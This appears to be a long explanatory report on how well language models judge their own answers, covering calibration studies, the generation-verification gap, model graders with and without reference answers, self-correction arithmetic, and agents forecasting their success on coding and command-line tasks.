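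Anything that raises every model's confidence by a similar amount will leave the weakest models with the largest errors in self-assessment. A bias towards their own work may have this effect. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) found that six models were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user.

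As with people, a fairer test would measure skill on different questions from those used to measure overconfidence. Researchers could use trial runs to pick questions that each model gets right about 60% of the time, so that the test is equally hard for all of them. If weaker models were still more overconfident, their lower scores could not explain the difference. Researchers would also have to compare how well the models' confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and test many more than six models.

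The code study reports no separate trials for measuring skill and did not match the difficulty of the questions. Its researchers suggest training models in different ways to check whether performance and self-assessment always improve together, but they left this experiment for future work.

### Similar scores, different confidence

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, came closer to a fair test. They registered their plan in advance and tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average, the models were 88% confident and 79% accurate. They were overconfident on logic problems from the American law school admission test, where they got 58.6% right, and underconfident on easier questions about science and reading passages. Only the smallest model, Llama 3.1-8B, was not underconfident on the easier questions.

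This pattern is the hard-easy effect, which people also show. Michael and colleagues think the simplest explanation is regression to the mean, since confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy and changes less with difficulty than accuracy does. They add that the models' average overconfidence partly reflects how many hard questions the tests contained. Llama 3.1-8B may have differed from the others only because the easy questions were harder for it.

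To control difficulty, the researchers built a new test called LifeEval. A model is given a person's sex and current age, guesses their age at death, and estimates the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers looked up the actual probability in American life tables. A model's score is therefore the true probability that its guesses are right, and doesn't depend on luck. Even the best possible guesses would be right only 56.8% of the time on average.

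Ten of the 11 models scored between 53% and 54.5%, and Llama 3.1-8B scored 48.4%. Their confidence varied much more. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and success rate across groups of answers with similar confidence. The last column shows how many points overconfidence rises when a question becomes one point harder, so a value of 1 means confidence does not change with difficulty.

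| Model | Score | Average confidence | Calibration error | Rise in overconfidence with difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3 | 53.0% | 79.8% | 0.267 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 53.5% | 72.0% | 0.185 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 48.4% | 59.9% | 0.142 | 0.94 |
| GPT-4o | 54.5% | 59.8% | 0.085 | 0.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.0% | 49.8% | 0.063 | 0.33 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54.4% | 57.2% | 0.031 | 0.05 |
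| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 53.4% | 0.025 | 0.09 |

Claude Haiku 3 guessed almost as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its calibration error was ten times as large. Its confidence was about the same whether its guess had to be within one year of the truth or within 20. Lower scores cannot explain these differences, so some models are better than others at judging their chances on this task.

The better-calibrated models are mostly the more capable ones, but ability may not be the reason. The five models that their developers market as reasoning models had an average calibration error of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the other six. A model trained to reason may be better at working out a probability step by step, which is a different skill from judging its own knowledge. It may also have memorised the life tables. The order in the table also does not follow ability closely. Llama 3.1-8B overrated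 its chances by 11.5 points, while the much larger Llama 3.1-70B overrated them by 18.5.

Other studies give mixed results on whether smaller or less capable models judge themselves worse. *Mind the Confidence Gap* (2025) reports that smaller models struggle to estimate their uncertainty. According to *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), Wen and colleagues found that small models were overconfident throughout, while larger ones were underconfident on easy tasks and overconfident on hard ones. The same paper cites Lacombe and colleagues, who found that more reasoning made models more overconfident, contrary to the LifeEval results. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that more capable Claude models were better at predicting which tasks they could solve, but found no such trend among Llama and GPT models.

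### The most accurate model and the best-calibrated one

ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, tested 15 models on 200 questions that they wrote themselves and kept private. A quarter of the questions were about physical situations, a quarter were precise calculations, and a quarter asked for a particular word in a well-known text. The rest asked for facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a kiosk on a Madrid street corner on a certain day. Each question had four options, and each model took the test three times. One human volunteer also took it, with internet access and one minute per question.

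The researchers report that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. They ranked the models by Brier score, which also depends on accuracy, so the last column of the table shows how much lower each model's score was than if it had always given its overall accuracy as its confidence. A negative number means that the model's own ratings scored worse than that fixed figure.

| Who took the test | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score | Gain from varying confidence |
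|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.040 |
| GPT-5 (standard) | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.062 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.079 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | −0.001 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.096 | 0.145 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | −0.120 |

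Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 had the same Brier score to three decimal places because Gemini got more answers right, but Claude's confidence was a better guide to which of its answers were right. The volunteer was less accurate than either model but improved their score the most by varying their confidence. Gemini ranked sixth among the models on calibration error, but its error varied by about 0.02 between runs, as much as the gap between it and first place.

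The more accurate of the 15 models were usually better calibrated, with a rank correlation of −0.81 between accuracy and calibration error. This does not show that ability improves calibration, because models A, B and C above would produce the same relationship. It is better to compare models with similar accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both got about 69% right, but Gemini's calibration error was twice as large.

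Newer models were not always better calibrated. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was by far the worst calibrated model in the test, behind two Gemini models from the previous generation. The newest models tested date from early 2026, so the rankings do not cover later models.

Each model also seems to have its own typical level of confidence. When Moran and Whiting asked 20 models whether they could answer questions, the models' average confidence was only weakly related to their average accuracy. Models that answered yes more often than others on one test tended to do so on the rest, and Google's Gemini models were consistently the most overconfident. More capable models are better calibrated on average in some tests, but a model's developer and training can matter as much as its ability, so anyone relying on a model's stated confidence has to measure how reliable it is for that model.

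### Efficiency on two-choice tasks

A model can be poorly calibrated and still be good at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. To test whether doing a task and judging one's own performance on it draw on the same skill, researchers therefore have to check whether stronger models have higher metacognitive efficiency, which is how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, given how well it does the task.

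Servajean and Servajean measured the ratio meta-d′/d′ for GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models had to decide whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether it was missing a "the". Their ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, so in judging their own answers they used most but not all of the information they had.

Efficiency did not consistently rise with skill. GPT-5 was far better than the other models at spotting a missing "the", with a d′ more than twice as high, but its efficiency was only a little higher, and the difference was too uncertain to count as meaningful. DeepSeek was the best at telling speech from writing but had the lowest efficiency. The area under the ROC curve, by contrast, closely followed d′, with a rank correlation of 0.9 across the nine combinations of model and task. In the Edinburgh puzzle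 study, people's discrimination also improved with skill while their efficiency did not.

### Why the ratio fails on open questions

Most questions that people ask language models do not have two options, and researchers can't calculate the ratio for open questions because it depends on d′. To calculate d′ for the grammar test, they need a reader to sort sentences into sound and faulty ones. A model asked who wrote a novel isn't sorting anything into two kinds.

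Researchers can still calculate d′ by treating the model's right and wrong answers as the two kinds of sentence, and its high or low confidence as the decision. If a model is highly confident about 69% of its right answers and 31% of its wrong ones, the usual formula gives a d′ of 1. But this d′ measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which is what meta-d′ is supposed to measure. Dividing meta-d′ by d′ should therefore give a ratio close to 1, whether the model's insight is good or bad.

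Cacioli (2026) used the ratio in an early version of *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* but dropped it for this reason. In Cacioli's data, the remaining differences between models almost perfectly followed the spread of confidence among right answers relative to the spread among wrong ones. The standard model assumes that the two spreads are equal.

In practice, the ratio can also be far from 1. Cacioli (2026), in *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, calculated it for one small model that answered the same 3,000 trivia questions twice, with its parameters stored at a different numerical precision each time. Across four subjects and both precisions, the ratio ranged from 0.47 to 1.54. Art and literature had the lowest ratio at one precision and the highest at the other, and the two rankings of subjects were unrelated. Ranking the subjects by area under the ROC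 curve gave the same order at both precisions.

All d′ values were below 0.9, and some were below 0.5. When d′ is 0.4, an error of 0.2 in meta-d′ changes the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ by 0.5, so small errors can easily change the subjects' ranking. A ratio far from 1 on open questions is therefore no better evidence about efficiency than a ratio close to 1.

### A measure for open questions, and a marking error

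Cacioli replaced the ratio with a measure from information theory:

share of uncertainty removed = I(correctness; confidence) / H(correctness)

H is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether an answer is right before anyone sees the confidence rating. It is 1 bit if half the answers are right, and less otherwise. I is how much the rating reduces this uncertainty on average. Model B in the earlier example gets 60% right, so H is 0.97 bits. Knowing whether a rating is 99% or 66% reduces the uncertainty to 0.86 bits, so the ratings remove about 12% of it.

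This measure works for any kind of question. It adjusts for how often a model is right but not for how much evidence the model had about each answer, so it does not measure efficiency in the earlier sense. It is better understood as another measure of discrimination, since in Cacioli's data it ranked the models exactly as the area under the ROC curve did.

Cacioli applied it to four small models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each, measuring confidence as the average log-probability of an answer's tokens. The table shows the results on 5,000 trivia questions and 3,000 other factual questions.

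| Model | Accuracy on trivia | Uncertainty removed, trivia | Uncertainty removed, second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, before chat training | 47.8% | 30% | 15% |
| Mistral-7B | 56.0% | 21% | 9% |
| Llama-3-8B, after chat training | 58.4% | 26% | 16% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 62.7% | 15% | 11% |

Earlier versions of the paper reported that the four models' ranking by accuracy was the exact reverse of their ranking by how informative their confidence was. This result was largely due to a marking error. The program that marked the answers often rejected a correct answer inside a longer sentence, and some models gave longer answers than others. It had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. After the correction, Mistral's accuracy rose by 13 points, and its confidence fell from the most informative of the four to the third most informative.

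The rank correlation between accuracy and informativeness is now −0.80 on the trivia questions and zero on the second set. With only four models, a correlation of 0.80 or more in either direction would arise by chance a third of the time. The grading mistake also matters for other studies of overconfidence, because a confident right answer marked wrong looks like a confident error. Cacioli warns that the corrected program still rejects some right answers.

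Differences in discrimination can change which model is more useful. If a user discards the half of each model's answers with the lowest confidence, accuracy on the trivia questions rises from 62.7% to 80.1% for Gemma and from 58.4% to 82.8% for the chat-trained Llama model. Gemma is therefore the better choice for someone who needs every question answered, but someone who can look up the doubtful half elsewhere would do better with Llama.

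How well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones also depends on the mix of questions. On a graduate economics exam, *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) found that models could recognise the hardest tasks, but that on the rest their difficulty ratings barely tracked their own success. In Moran and Whiting's data, the link between confidence and performance collapsed when they removed the questions on which all the models agreed. A test with many trivial or impossible questions can therefore make a model seem to judge itself well, even if its confidence barely predicts its success on the questions in between.

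Ability and discrimination are thus less closely linked than one might expect. On two-choice tasks, discrimination improves with skill because a better model has more evidence to work with, but the small studies of open questions show no reliable relationship. Neither result supports the shared-skill reading, but they come from three models and four models, too few to rule it out. With four models, a perfect ranking in either direction would arise by chance one time in twelve.

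## Whether a language model must be able to solve a problem to judge an answer to it

On the shared-skill reading, judging an answer uses the same ability as producing it. Confidence ratings test this only indirectly. A more direct test is to have someone judge answers and check whether they judge badly where they also answer badly. Kruger and Dunning did this by having students grade their classmates' grammar tests. Language models suit this test because one model can attempt a problem dozens of times and then judge solutions by many other models.

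Researchers call the difference between how well a model checks answers and how well it produces them the *generation-verification gap*. A model with a large gap can judge answers it could not have found itself.

### When checking is easier than doing

Suppose someone has to find two whole numbers larger than 1 whose product is 8,051. Dividing by each prime in turn (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on) takes 23 divisions to reach 83, which goes into 8,051 exactly 97 times. Checking the answer takes one multiplication, 83 × 97, and the person checking doesn't need to know any method for finding factors. A computer can multiply two large primes to get a 600-digit product in a fraction of a second, but nobody knows how to recover the primes from the product with an ordinary computer in a practical amount of time.

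A reader can catch every wrong answer to this problem by multiplying, but has no such test for a long proof in ordinary prose. A proof with forty sound steps may still fail because it overlooks one case. To notice, the reader has to think of that case, which takes much of the ability needed to write the proof. Advice can be just as hard to check. A recommendation to sell a house may be wrong because of a tax rule it leaves out, and a reader who doesn't know the rule won't notice the mistake.

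*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of generation-verification gap. Factoring has a *computational* gap, because finding the solution takes more work than checking it. A *factual* gap is like recognising a name on a list without being able to recall it. An *aesthetic* gap exists where people can see that Shakespeare's prose is brilliant but could not write it. Researchers can measure computational and factual gaps against known right answers, but they have no such standard for aesthetic ones.

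### Fifteen models as solvers and checkers

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, tested 15 models as both solvers and checkers, ranging from Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters to GPT-4o. They used 12 benchmarks, with 2,347 maths problems, 1,196 college-level knowledge questions and 901 problems that required reasoning about a text or a scientific question. Each model attempted every problem 64 times, and its share of correct attempts measured its solving ability. Each model then judged solutions by all 15 models without seeing the correct answer, writing out its reasoning before giving a verdict of correct or incorrect.

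Zhou and colleagues scored the verdicts by balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = (share of right solutions accepted + share of wrong solutions rejected) / 2

A checker that accepts everything scores 0.5, as does one that guesses.

Across all problems, models that were better at solving problems were also better at checking answers, and in maths and knowledge the relationship was nearly linear. The shared-skill reading predicts this. But the relationship changed when the researchers grouped the problems by difficulty, measured by the 15 models' average success rate.

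| Average success rate | How checking changed with solving ability |
|---|---|
| 10–30% (hard) | Little gain. Balanced accuracy levelled off at about 0.65 in maths and stayed flat in the other two domains |
| 40–50% (medium) | Nearly a straight line, with a correlation above 0.9 |
| 80–90% (easy) | A straight line up to a solving rate of about 90%, then a steep rise |

On one set of hard maths problems, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, but both had a balanced accuracy of about 0.7 as checkers. Even on the medium problems, Qwen3-32B solved about 80% and scored only 0.75 as a checker, while a model that solved about 50% scored around 0.7. Checking accuracy therefore rises only slightly with solving accuracy, even though the two are highly correlated.

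"Hard" here means hard for these 15 models, which date from 2024 and 2025. Newer models would find many of these problems easier.

### Checking by solving the problem again

Zhou and colleagues found that models checking an answer often solved the problem themselves and compared the two answers. On hard problems, their own answers were often wrong, which led them to reject correct solutions. In a large sample of GPT-4o's verdicts, 39.1% of the wrongful rejections on hard problems contained this kind of mistake.

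This method can be worse than guessing. Suppose a problem has three options and the checker always picks a wrong one. It will reject every right solution. When the solver is also wrong, their answers will match about half the time, because there are only two wrong options, so the checker will reject only about half of the wrong solutions. Its balanced accuracy, the average of 0 and 0.5, is about 0.25. With ten options, wrong answers would match less often, and the checker would score about 0.44. Zhou and colleagues found scores below 0.5 on the hard reasoning problems, some of which had only three options.

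A checker that solves the problem again depends on its solving ability by design. If it solves a share p of the problems, and wrong answers never coincide, it accepts a share p of the right solutions and rejects all the wrong ones:

balanced accuracy = (p + 1) / 2

A model that solves 80% of the problems would therefore score 0.90, but Qwen3-32B scored only about 0.75 on the medium maths problems. Part of the shortfall may come from common wrong answers that both solver and checker reach. Reading a plausible but wrong solution may also have made the checker less accurate.

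The checkers had trouble spotting plausible mistakes. On maths problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama 3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. To make the comparison fair, the researchers used only problems that every model had got wrong at least once. Weak solvers often contradicted themselves, made arithmetic mistakes or never gave a final answer, which a checker can notice without solving the problem. Strong solvers tended to make one early mistake and reason consistently from there.

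A checker can improve a weak solver's accuracy more than a strong solver's. On fairly easy maths problems, the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 was 10.3 percentage points less accurate than the 27-billion-parameter version. When GPT-4o filtered out the solutions it judged wrong, the difference fell to 2.5 points.

### What a correlation across models can show

Larger models with better training are usually better at many tasks, including translation, law and arithmetic, so solving problems and checking answers would correlate across models even if they used separate abilities. Both also depend on what a model knows. The correlation, like the 1999 grading results, is therefore as consistent with shared information as with a shared skill.

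Models that solve problems equally well don't always check answers equally well, which weakens the case that solving and checking rely on a single ability. On the easiest maths problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly everything, but their balanced accuracy as checkers differed by about 0.1. Zhou and colleagues suggest that some models are better than others at spotting subtle mistakes in another model's reasoning, even when they can all solve the problem.

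Researchers can learn more by changing a single model's knowledge and testing whether its answers and judgements change together. Davidson and colleagues did this by teaching models new facts.

### Facts that a model recognises but cannot recall

Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts, such as that a drug called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. They trained eight models from four families on ten differently worded sentences about each fact. During training, they tested whether a model could name the cure when asked, accept the right cure when someone proposed it, and reject a wrong one. The training sentences included no such questions.

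The models consistently learned to judge proposed answers before they could recall the correct answers. At some points, they judged well above chance while recalling almost nothing. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, recall collapsed, but their accuracy in judging answers declined more gradually and levelled off at a higher level.

In another experiment, the researchers replaced the answers in the training sentences with new ones. The models stopped giving the old answers but still accepted them as correct, along with the new ones. If the models had checked a proposed answer by recalling the right one and comparing the two, they would have rejected the old answers. This is good evidence that recalling a fact and judging a proposed one are partly separate abilities in these models, even though both come from the same training sentences.

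Davidson and colleagues found a similar gap in larger commercial models, using real facts. When they asked GPT-5.4 for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, it was right 50% of the time. It accepted 80% of true scores and rejected 88% of false ones. If two fans disagree about a score, one is right, and they ask the model about each claim separately, it will accept only the true score in about 70% of cases (0.80 × 0.88). It will accept only the false one in about 2%, and both or neither in the rest.

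Comparing 50% with these figures exaggerates the gap, because yes-or-no questions are easier to guess. A model that could recall half the scores and guessed at random on the rest would judge 75% of the claims correctly. GPT-5.4 averaged 84%. If it was always right when it could recall the score, it was right about 68% of the time when it couldn't. It therefore recognised some scores that it couldn't recall, but far from all of them.

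The models could not reliably recall facts that rarely appear in writing, such as old lottery numbers, or judge answers about them. Letting the models reason for longer made no meaningful difference to recall or checking overall. The smallest model, GPT-5.4 Nano, refused most requests to recall the less common kinds of facts, which it almost never got right. It was less cautious about judging answers that someone else proposed, so a model's willingness to judge an answer does not indicate that it knows the subject.

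### Graders that could not answer the question

Companies and researchers often use one language model to grade another's answers. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested whether such graders misjudge answers to questions they cannot answer themselves. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, and the researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from an existing test. Six models answered all 200 questions, and people marked the 1,200 answers, with finance professionals marking the finance ones. Five of the models then served as graders.

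In the main comparison, a grader received one right and one wrong answer to the same question and had to pick the right one. It worked without help, with its own earlier answer as a reference, or with a correct reference answer written by a person. The table shows the graders' agreement with the human markers as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Grader | Could answer, no reference | Could not answer, no reference | Could not answer, own answer as reference | Could not answer, human reference |
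|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5-34B | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Without a reference, every grader did much worse on questions it had answered wrongly. Those questions were probably harder for everyone to grade, so this alone does not show that a grader's own ignorance was the cause. But a human reference greatly improved grading on the same questions and answers. GPT-4o's agreement rose from 0.30 to 0.83, slightly above its agreement without a reference on questions it could answer.

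The 1999 training experiment had no group that received only an answer key. In this study, the reference answers served as a key, and they prevented most of the graders' failures without making the graders any better at finance. This supports the shared-information reading. However, a reference also changes the task, because the grader can compare two texts instead of working out whether one is right. The result shows that a correct answer can replace the missing ability, but judging without one may still require that ability.

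The reference has to be correct. On questions GPT-4o had answered correctly, its own answers worked nearly as well as human references once people had verified them. Wrong references, which people had made by editing correct ones, were worse than no reference. Unverified references are risky even in published tests. When Krumdick and colleagues reviewed the GPT-4 reference answers for the 40 added questions, they found 15 with a wrong result or invalid reasoning.

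Graders also do not always use a correct reference when they have one. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced reference answers with ones that conflicted with what the graders had learned in training, and the graders often failed to follow them. Krumdick and colleagues found a case where a grader identified a reference as wrong and still graded the answer correctly. Ignoring the reference is useful when the grader is right, but it will also lead the grader to reject a correct reference when its own answer is wrong.

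Sometimes a grader lacks information that skill cannot replace. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, describe a system that was asked the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. One of the three passages it retrieved gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot, but the system answered that the passages did not settle the question. A grader given only the answer found nothing wrong in three attempts. The same grader found the mistake when it was also given the passages.

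Kumar and colleagues also compared three graders whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17. On a test of whether claims agreed with their sources, the graders' balanced accuracy was between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Showing a cheap grader the source therefore improved accuracy far more than switching to a more expensive grader.

### Checking one's own answer

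A model has extra difficulty rejecting its own false answers because it usually gave them a high enough probability to generate them, whereas it may give a user's false answer a low probability. GPT-5.4's 88% rejection rate for false basketball scores is therefore a poor guide to how often it would reject false scores it had generated itself.

Krumdick and colleagues found that graders accepted their own wrong answers more often than other models' wrong answers. The difference was especially large when the graders had no reference answer or used their own as the reference, and a human reference reduced it. This fits Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' finding that models are more confident in an answer when it is their own.

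Developers nevertheless often ask a model to review and correct its answer. Early results were discouraging, and Huang and colleagues titled a 2024 paper *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. The models they tested are now several generations old, and researchers have since trained models specifically to correct themselves. But in October 2026, Kumar and colleagues still took it as established that models do not reliably correct their own reasoning without dependable outside feedback.

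Some arithmetic shows why this is difficult. Suppose that a share p of the first answers are right. A review fixes each wrong answer with probability f and spoils each right answer with probability s. The change in accuracy is

(1 − p) × f − p × s

If 80% of a model's first answers are right, review raises its accuracy only if the share of wrong answers it fixes (f) is more than four times the share of right answers it spoils (s). A model that spoils 5% of its right answers must therefore fix more than 20% of its wrong ones. The more accurate the first answers are, the more right answers there are to spoil. To fix a wrong answer, the model has to detect the mistake and then find the right answer, which it failed to do the first time.

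Self-correction is easier when a mistake is visible in the answer itself. Kumar and colleagues tested a model on following instructions, which can include limits on length or format. Its first answers met 84% of the requirements. The figure rose to 87% when the researchers simply told the model to revise, and to 90% when they gave it an exact list of the requirements it had missed. Feedback from a grader that had not seen the task lowered the figure to 70%, and further rounds of such feedback lowered it more. Feedback from a grader that saw the user's request but not the requirements lowered it nearly as much. On arithmetic problems, the loss was too small to distinguish from chance.

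Bad feedback can therefore be worse than none, because a model asked to act on a false complaint may change something that was right. The model cannot reliably tell false complaints from true ones if it lacks the same information the grader lacked.

### Tests, proof checkers and tasks without either

Some outside tools make it possible to judge an answer without being able to produce it. A calculator can multiply two proposed factors to check that they give the original number. A computer can run a program on inputs for which the right output is known. A proof checker is a program that tests whether each step of a proof written in a formal language follows from the earlier ones. A model or a person can run it without being able to find the proof, or even understand it.

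Even with tests and proof checkers, people still have to know what a correct result would look like, although this often takes less skill than producing one. Tests cover only the inputs somebody thought of, and a model that misunderstood a request may write the same misunderstanding into both the program and its tests. A proof checker can confirm that a formal statement is true but not that it means what the mathematician intended.

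A reference answer is another substitute for skill, for people as well as models. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), two of the researchers graded answers to legal questions without specialised legal expertise, using the official answers and the relevant legal texts. Their grades agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.88. But somebody has to work out the reference answer first, so references are useful for exams, where many people answer the same question, and much less useful for new work, where the right answer isn't yet known.

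Without a reference answer, checking can mean doing the whole task again. For *BigFinanceBench* (2026), a test of financial research, a second finance expert reviewed every question and repeated the first expert's calculation. This kind of check is reliable because the reviewer has the skill to do the task, so a judge without that skill can't rely on it.

Written grading criteria help a model judge answers, but only partly. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a model's grades for financial work had a correlation of only 0.20 with experts' grades when it had no detailed criteria, and 0.63 when it did. The higher correlation still leaves about 60% of the variation in the experts' grades unexplained. The comparison also somewhat overstates the benefit of the criteria, because someone without financial expertise wrote the instructions the model used when it had no criteria.

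For legal advice and other work that depends on judgement, even experts may disagree about what counts as a good answer. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes an essay from the Thai bar exam to which three human examiners gave scores of 1, 7 and 8. The essay reached an acceptable conclusion but did not cite the provision that decided the case. The examiner who gave it 1 considered this a serious failing. Three language models noticed the missing citation but still gave the essay between 5.5 and 6. The graders disagreed about how much the omission mattered, a question no proof checker or test can settle. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) also found that a model and human examiners gave substantially different grades to written work on a Polish exam for members of a public appeals body.

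Language models tend to make the same mistakes, which limits the value of consulting a second model when no outside aid exists. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) looked at 92 wrong verdicts that one model had given on answers to health questions. Three other models repeated the wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, compared with the 27.5% expected if their mistakes had been independent. Agreement between models is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between people who judged independently.

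Researchers can correct for a grader's mistakes by having people mark some of the same answers. But *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that if the grader is no more accurate than the model it grades, no such correction can reduce the number of human-marked answers needed by more than half. If people working alone would have to mark 1,000 answers to measure a new model's accuracy, they would still have to mark at least 500 with the grader's help.

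## How well language models predict their own success on whole tasks

Someone deciding whether to give a language model a job needs to know beforehand whether it will succeed, when there is no answer to check. Many of these jobs go to *agents*, which are language models that a program runs in a loop so that they can read files, run commands, look at the results and choose their next step.

Predicting success on a whole job is harder than rating a single answer, partly because small misjudgements compound. Suppose a job has 20 steps that must all go right, and an agent gets each one right 95% of the time. It will complete the job 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). If it estimates its success rate per step at 98%, it will predict 67%, so a 3-point error per step becomes a 31-point error for the job.

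Agents can also notice mistakes and repair them. If this agent repaired half of its mistakes, it would complete the job 60% of the time. A good forecast therefore has to account for how often the agent makes mistakes, how often it notices them, and whether the tools and files it needs will be available.

### Forecasts before the work begins

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (December 2025), Barkan, Black and Sourbut asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 Python programming tasks. They warned the models that failing after a confident prediction would be a very serious mistake. The models attempted the tasks separately, and the researchers switched off hidden reasoning so that the models could not solve a task before making their forecast.

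Every model overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. The Claude series was the only one in which more capable models seemed better at this, and those models were also less overconfident. Even so, most Claude models were worse at predicting which tasks they would solve than several Llama and GPT models.

A model can solve these programming tasks in a single reply, so they are not whole jobs. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) used longer tasks that an agent carries out on a computer's command line, such as configuring a system or repairing a program. It compared GLM-5.2, one of the strongest models whose parameters are public, with two models small enough to run on a consumer device. Each model forecast its chance of success from the task description alone, then attempted every task 32 times, which gives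 a much more reliable success rate than a single attempt. The forecasts in the table are each model's success rate plus its published overconfidence.

| Model | Success, easier test | Forecast, easier test | Success, harder test | Forecast, harder test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 86% | 62% | 77% |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 77% | 32% | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 80% | 22% | 63% |

On the easier test, the three models' success rates differed by up to 31 percentage points but their forecasts by only 9, so the weakest model overrated itself the most, which is the Dunning-Kruger pattern. On the harder test, all three lowered their forecasts, but by less than their success rates fell.

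The same forecast can be accurate for one model and wrong for another. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of its 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. On another, GLM-5.2 predicted 96% and succeeded 29 times, while Qwen3.5-9B predicted 18% and succeeded once. Qwen3.5-9B sometimes gave a low forecast for a task it could rarely do, but a user would not have known which of its forecasts to believe.

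*Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (Cheng, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models recognise when a missing tool makes a task impossible. The researchers created 1,036 impossible tasks by removing tools that several strong models had all used to complete the original versions. Before starting each task, nine models had to judge whether it was feasible. GPT-5.5 wrongly went ahead with 23.5% of the impossible tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro with 54.6% and Qwen3.5-9B with 73.9%.

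These differences do not match differences in the models' ability to do the tasks. On the original tasks, with all the tools available, GPT-5.5 succeeded 51.1% of the time, Qwen3.5-9B 57.9% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 59.6%. A model that refused every task would score perfectly on the impossible ones, so those figures need some caution. Still, they show that a model can be as good as another at using tools but much worse at noticing that a tool is missing.

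The newest systems are too pessimistic in some forecasts about themselves. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra how long tasks would take them, and the forecasts were mostly too long. People, by contrast, tend to underestimate how long tasks will take, which psychologists call the planning fallacy. But an agent that overestimates how long a task will take may still be too sure of finishing it correctly, so this result is only weak evidence about forecasts of success.

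### Estimates during and after the work

Barkan and colleagues expected an agent to predict its own success better once it had seen the files and tried a few things. They gave ten OpenAI and Claude models 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a test in which an agent fixes a reported fault in real software. After each action, the agent estimated its chance of eventually succeeding.

All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. They quickly gained confidence on tasks they went on to solve, which at first improved their discrimination. But they also slowly gained confidence on tasks they were failing, and in the later steps their discrimination fell below its starting level. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in this experiment, became substantially less overconfident. Models that reasoned before acting did no better than the others.

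For *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues tested three newer models in February 2026 on 100 harder tasks from SWE-bench Pro. A typical solution changed about 107 lines of code in four files. One copy of a model attempted each task, and another copy estimated the chance of success. The second copy could read the software's files but not run the code. It gave its estimate before the work, during it or after seeing the finished solution. In another version, the researchers told it to look for bugs before estimating.

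The table shows overconfidence in percentage points, with the area under the ROC curve in brackets.

| Model | Success rate | Before the work | After the work | After looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | +35 (0.62) | +39 (0.58) | +26 (0.55) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | +77 (0.53) | +55 (0.51) | +40 (0.57) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | +37 (0.64) | +34 (0.55) | +20 (0.64) |

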